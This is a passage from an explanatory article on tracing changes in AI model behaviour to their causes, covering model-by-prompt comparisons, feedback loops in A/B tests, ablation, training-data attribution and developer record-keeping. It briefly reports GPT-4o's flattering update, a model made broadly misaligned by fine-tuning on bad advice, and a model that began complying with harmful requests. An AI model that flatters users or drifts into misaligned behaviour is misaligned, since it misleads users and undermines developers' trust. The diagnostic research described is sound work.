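The first of these involves a feedback loop, which staff completed by hand when they acted on users' complaints. The deletion bug didn't come from a feedback loop. Users experienced both as the same decline, so no one could have used the pattern of complaints to tell them apart.

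### Crossing old and new models with old and new prompts

Once the developer has ruled out the grader, the servers and the product settings, it can ask how much of the rise came from the model and how much from what people sent it. To find out, it runs both models on messages from before and after the release. Suppose the rates per 100,000 turns are:

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
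| Old model | 10 | 16 |
| New model | 14 | 26 |

Changing only the model adds 4, and changing only the prompts adds 6. Changing both adds 16, so 6 of the rise comes from the interaction: the new model is especially prone to the behaviour on the new prompts. The interaction doesn't belong to either side. If one changes the model first, the model gets 4 and the prompts get 12. In the other order, the prompts get 6 and the model gets 10. Averaging the two orders shares the interaction equally:

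model: (4 + 10)/2 = 7

prompts: (6 + 12)/2 = 9

Since equal sharing is a convention, a developer should publish all four rates. It should also check that the rate for the new model on new prompts matches the rate in live traffic. A gap would point to a difference between the test environment and the product. OpenAI found the source of its worst forecasting errors this way.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, made this comparison with OpenAI's image generators. They randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, and asked them to make at least ten attempts to recreate a picture. Afterwards, the researchers ran both groups' prompts on both models at the same time, so that later changes to the models couldn't affect the comparison.

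Prompts written for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher on a measure of similarity when DALL-E 3 ran them. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored a further 0.0079 higher. The paper attributes about half of the improvement to the model and half to people adapting their prompts. That split depends on measuring the effect of the new model first and the new prompts second. When DALL-E 2 ran the newer prompts, they scored only 0.0020 higher than the older ones, which isn't statistically significant. Averaging the two orders attributes about 70% of the improvement to the model and about 30% to the prompts.

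Because people were assigned to models at random, the difference in their prompts came from the models, apart from chance. A chatbot's new traffic also reflects new users and outside events, so the 9 in the first example includes their effects as well as adaptation.

Redeploying the original model is another way to measure how much users have adapted. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022), people gave instructions to an agent in a game, and the agent was retrained on their feedback after each round. Its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1% over 11 rounds. The researchers then deployed the first and last agents side by side. The first scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%, so roughly a fifth of the improvement came from people changing how they used the agent. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) found almost no such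 effect in a game about describing abstract shapes. Their retrained model's success rate rose from 31% to 82%, while the original model scored 33% when redeployed.

### Why an A/B test measures a version and misses the loop

An ordinary A/B test is a good way to measure what a model version does to its users, because outside events affect both groups alike. But data from both groups are usually used to train one shared successor, in which case the test can't measure how each version would have affected a successor trained only on its own group's data.

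Hardt's recursion makes this precise. Suppose each group has its own successor, and there is no penalty in training. Group A's next value is s + b·x(A) and group B's is s + b·x(B), where s is the contribution of the stable signal and b is the feedback strength. Subtracting one from the other gives

next gap = b × current gap

If the groups start 100 apart and b is 0.9, the gap is 90 after one round and 81 after two. With a shared successor, the gap is zero after one round whether b is 0.2 or 1.2.

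The subtraction also removes s, even if s has changed since the last round. Outside changes that affect both groups equally therefore don't distort this estimate of b, although they do distort the estimate from three successive versions.

Even a little mixing between groups can make a runaway loop look as if it were settling. If a share w of each successor's data comes from its own group and the rest from the other, the gap is multiplied by b(2w − 1) each round. With b = 1.1 and w = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.88, so the gap shrinks, although without mixing it would grow by 10% each round.

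Such mixing has been studied in recommender systems, where both algorithms keep learning during the test. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran simulations in which ordinary tests sometimes exaggerated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations almost tenfold. They also analysed the field experiment on recent content that Li and colleagues cite, in which the platform assigned whole countries to the old or new algorithm. Among countries with the old algorithm, consumption of recent content rose more where people's interests overlapped more with those of people in countries with the new one. This would be expected if shared data carried the effect across, though Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this before-and-after analysis isn't fully rigorous.

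Some safeguards take fewer resources than separating the data. Li and colleagues suggest gradually moving more users to the algorithm that appears better. If overall performance falls as its share of users grows, the other algorithm is probably better. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead proposes weighting each data point by how likely it was to come from each group.

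A language model's developer can calculate the probability that either version would have written a given answer, and can use these probabilities to weight the data. But small differences between the versions multiply over a long answer. If one version makes every token 1% more probable, a 500-token answer becomes about 145 times more probable, so a few answers can dominate the weighted data. Weighting also would not remove the effect of changes in the users.

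### An experiment with separate feedback streams

An experiment that could measure a chatbot's feedback loop would need three groups of randomly assigned users, who stay in their groups throughout:

1. In the *closed-loop* group, people use the latest version, and their feedback trains its successor.
2. In the *frozen* group, people keep the original model.
3. In the *cut-loop* group, people also get a new version each round, but the feedback that trains it comes from the frozen group.

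All new versions go through the same training process with the same amount of feedback. After each round, the developer grades live traffic from all three groups and runs every version on one fixed set of prompts.

If the closed-loop and cut-loop versions change in the same way, they are probably learning preferences that users already had. If the closed-loop version moves further from the cut-loop version with each round, its own influence on the data more likely explains the change. GPT-4o's flattering update left open which of these was the cause. A test needs more than one round to distinguish them, and three is a sensible minimum.

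The comparison is imperfect because feedback on the original model is off-policy for the cut-loop versions, which alone could make them learn differently. The developer could reduce the problem by occasionally showing people in the frozen group an answer from the latest cut-loop version and using their ratings of it.

University researchers have run small experiments with separate streams. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of learning from players' reactions over three rounds, then continued the best one for three more. The study took four weeks and 7,230 games, and cost $11,180. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* compared five variants over five rounds for $16,769. Every worker played with all the variants, though, so habits they learned with one could affect their feedback on another. The seven-round comparison in an earlier study, *Continual Learning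 for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021), cost $7,165.

Training would be the main expense for a large chatbot. Three rounds with two learning groups and three repeat runs of each version would require 18 training runs instead of the company's usual three. Each group would also supply only part of the usual feedback. Brennan and colleagues warn that less data can make both models worse, and by different amounts if the groups differ in size, so the groups should be the same size.

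The groups would also have to be big enough to reveal rare behaviours, which can take millions of graded turns. Some people would be using a version that the company suspects is worse for them, so the company would need a rule for stopping the test early.

Meta's trial with heart reactions came close to this design, but the company would also have needed to train each version's successor on the heart reactions from that version's group of users.

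### Removing one reward or data source

When the suspected cause is part of the training process, the developer can retrain the model without it, which researchers call ablation. For GPT-4o, that would mean repeating the April 2025 update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. For the goblins, it would mean training GPT-5.5 without the Nerdy reward, then without the model-written examples, then without both.

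Removing one change at a time can mislead if the causes work together. Suppose a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 turns with neither of two changes, 10 times with either one alone, and 30 times with both. Removing either change eliminates the whole rise, so each appears to account for all of it. OpenAI said that several changes in the GPT-4o update together weakened the primary reward signal, which could involve an interaction of this kind. Testing every combination of five changes would take 32 training runs, so a developer has to test only the combinations most likely to be responsible.

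Chance can also change a model's behaviour. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that training twice on the same data can produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. If the rate of a behaviour varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a 5-point drop after an ablation could easily be chance. With 12 runs with the ablation and 12 without, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and a 5-point drop is very unlikely to be chance.

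Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on thousands of examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to a broader set of questions were then misaligned. They repeated the fine-tuning with a fifth of the examples removed, using 12 runs for each filtered dataset. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the fifth they had estimated to be most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

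### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Paulo and colleagues chose those examples with training-data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour. The best-known method, influence functions, estimates what would happen if the developer removed one example and retrained. For a training example z and an output q, the score is

g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Each g is a gradient, which describes how the model's error on that text changes as the weights change. The score is high when training on z would also make q more likely. H describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights move in each direction, and its inverse emphasizes directions in which the loss curves less. H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it. The theory assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it seldom has.

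Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether these scores find the right examples. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, and checked whether three versions of the method picked out those sentences. For one construction ("there are few cars"), up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences were of the right kind. The best result was 35% for facts and 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where an ordinary word search scored 100%.

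Many of the misses were still related to the output, such as sentences that mentioned only one of a fact's two subjects. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The result for reflexives suggests that when a behaviour consists of using particular words, as with OpenAI's goblins, a text search may be the best first step.

Finding influential examples also doesn't guarantee that removing them will help. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that none of the attribution methods it tested beat random removal for most behaviours of an OLMo model. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". Yet the model told users that their feelings were valid just as often after the researchers removed 10% of the data.

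Paulo and colleagues' results suggest why this can happen. Training on a random 5% of their bad advice produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. When many examples can each teach the same behaviour, removing any small set of them may not stop the behaviour, even if the scores rank the examples correctly. Removing a whole data source is then a better test. The scores also worked best for the model that had produced them, which limits how much money a developer can save by calculating them on a different model.

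Filtering has worked in other cases. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined OLMo 2 7B, which had begun to comply with some harmful requests after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal state) identified the pairs responsible, and retraining without those pairs significantly reduced the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that probes can perform about as well as more complex methods while running 20 times faster.

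Tracing a change to particular training examples does not show that a feedback loop caused it unless the developer also knows where those examples came from. If OpenAI knew which of the goblin examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data a model had written, it could retrain without them and measure how much they had contributed to the change.

### Natural experiments and the records developers need

Outsiders, who can't retrain a company's model, can sometimes use an event that changes one cause and leaves the others unchanged. The 2025 routing fault was much more common on Anthropic's own service than on Bedrock. Suppose a business used Sonnet 4 through both, and its failures per 1,000 tasks rose from 20 to 50 on Anthropic's service and from 20 to 25 on Bedrock. The difference between the two rises gives an estimated effect of 25 failures per 1,000 tasks, provided that failures would otherwise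 have changed equally on both. Qiu and colleagues' regression kink design used the dates of version switches in a similar way.

Such comparisons need accurate dates. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), first reported identified causes in mid-September, but the first bug had appeared on 5 August. Anyone who dated the change from those entries would have counted weeks of faulty answers as normal.

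Users' own records and public code histories can fill some of the gaps. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found the agent increasingly editing code without researching it first. Her findings closely matched the symptoms that Anthropic later explained. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch used the public code history to trace a regression in Codex to a version released on 1 October 2025. OpenAI's investigation that month had tested every version since 0.40 without identifying it.

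Only the developer can follow a change all the way into training, and only if it has kept the necessary records:

- For each response in a sample, the version of the weights, system prompt and serving software, the hardware, the settings, any memory in the context, and the user's experiment group.
- The probability that the model gave to its response, which Chen and colleagues logged for every action. Weighting methods depend on it.
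- For each training example, who or which model wrote it, when, how it entered the data, and how each reward signal scored it.
- Old weights, along with the training settings and data needed to repeat a run.
- Frozen graders, and a random sample of old responses for them to relabel.

Companies don't always have these available. Tibo's team could trace individual complaints to the exact hardware only after it had improved Codex's feedback command. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off, to reduce the number of possible causes. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, explains that Goodfire's work on the model required the preference data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations as well as the finished model.

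Keeping conversations also reduces users' privacy. A developer can keep version numbers, group labels and grader results after deleting the text they describe, but it can't replay a deleted conversation.
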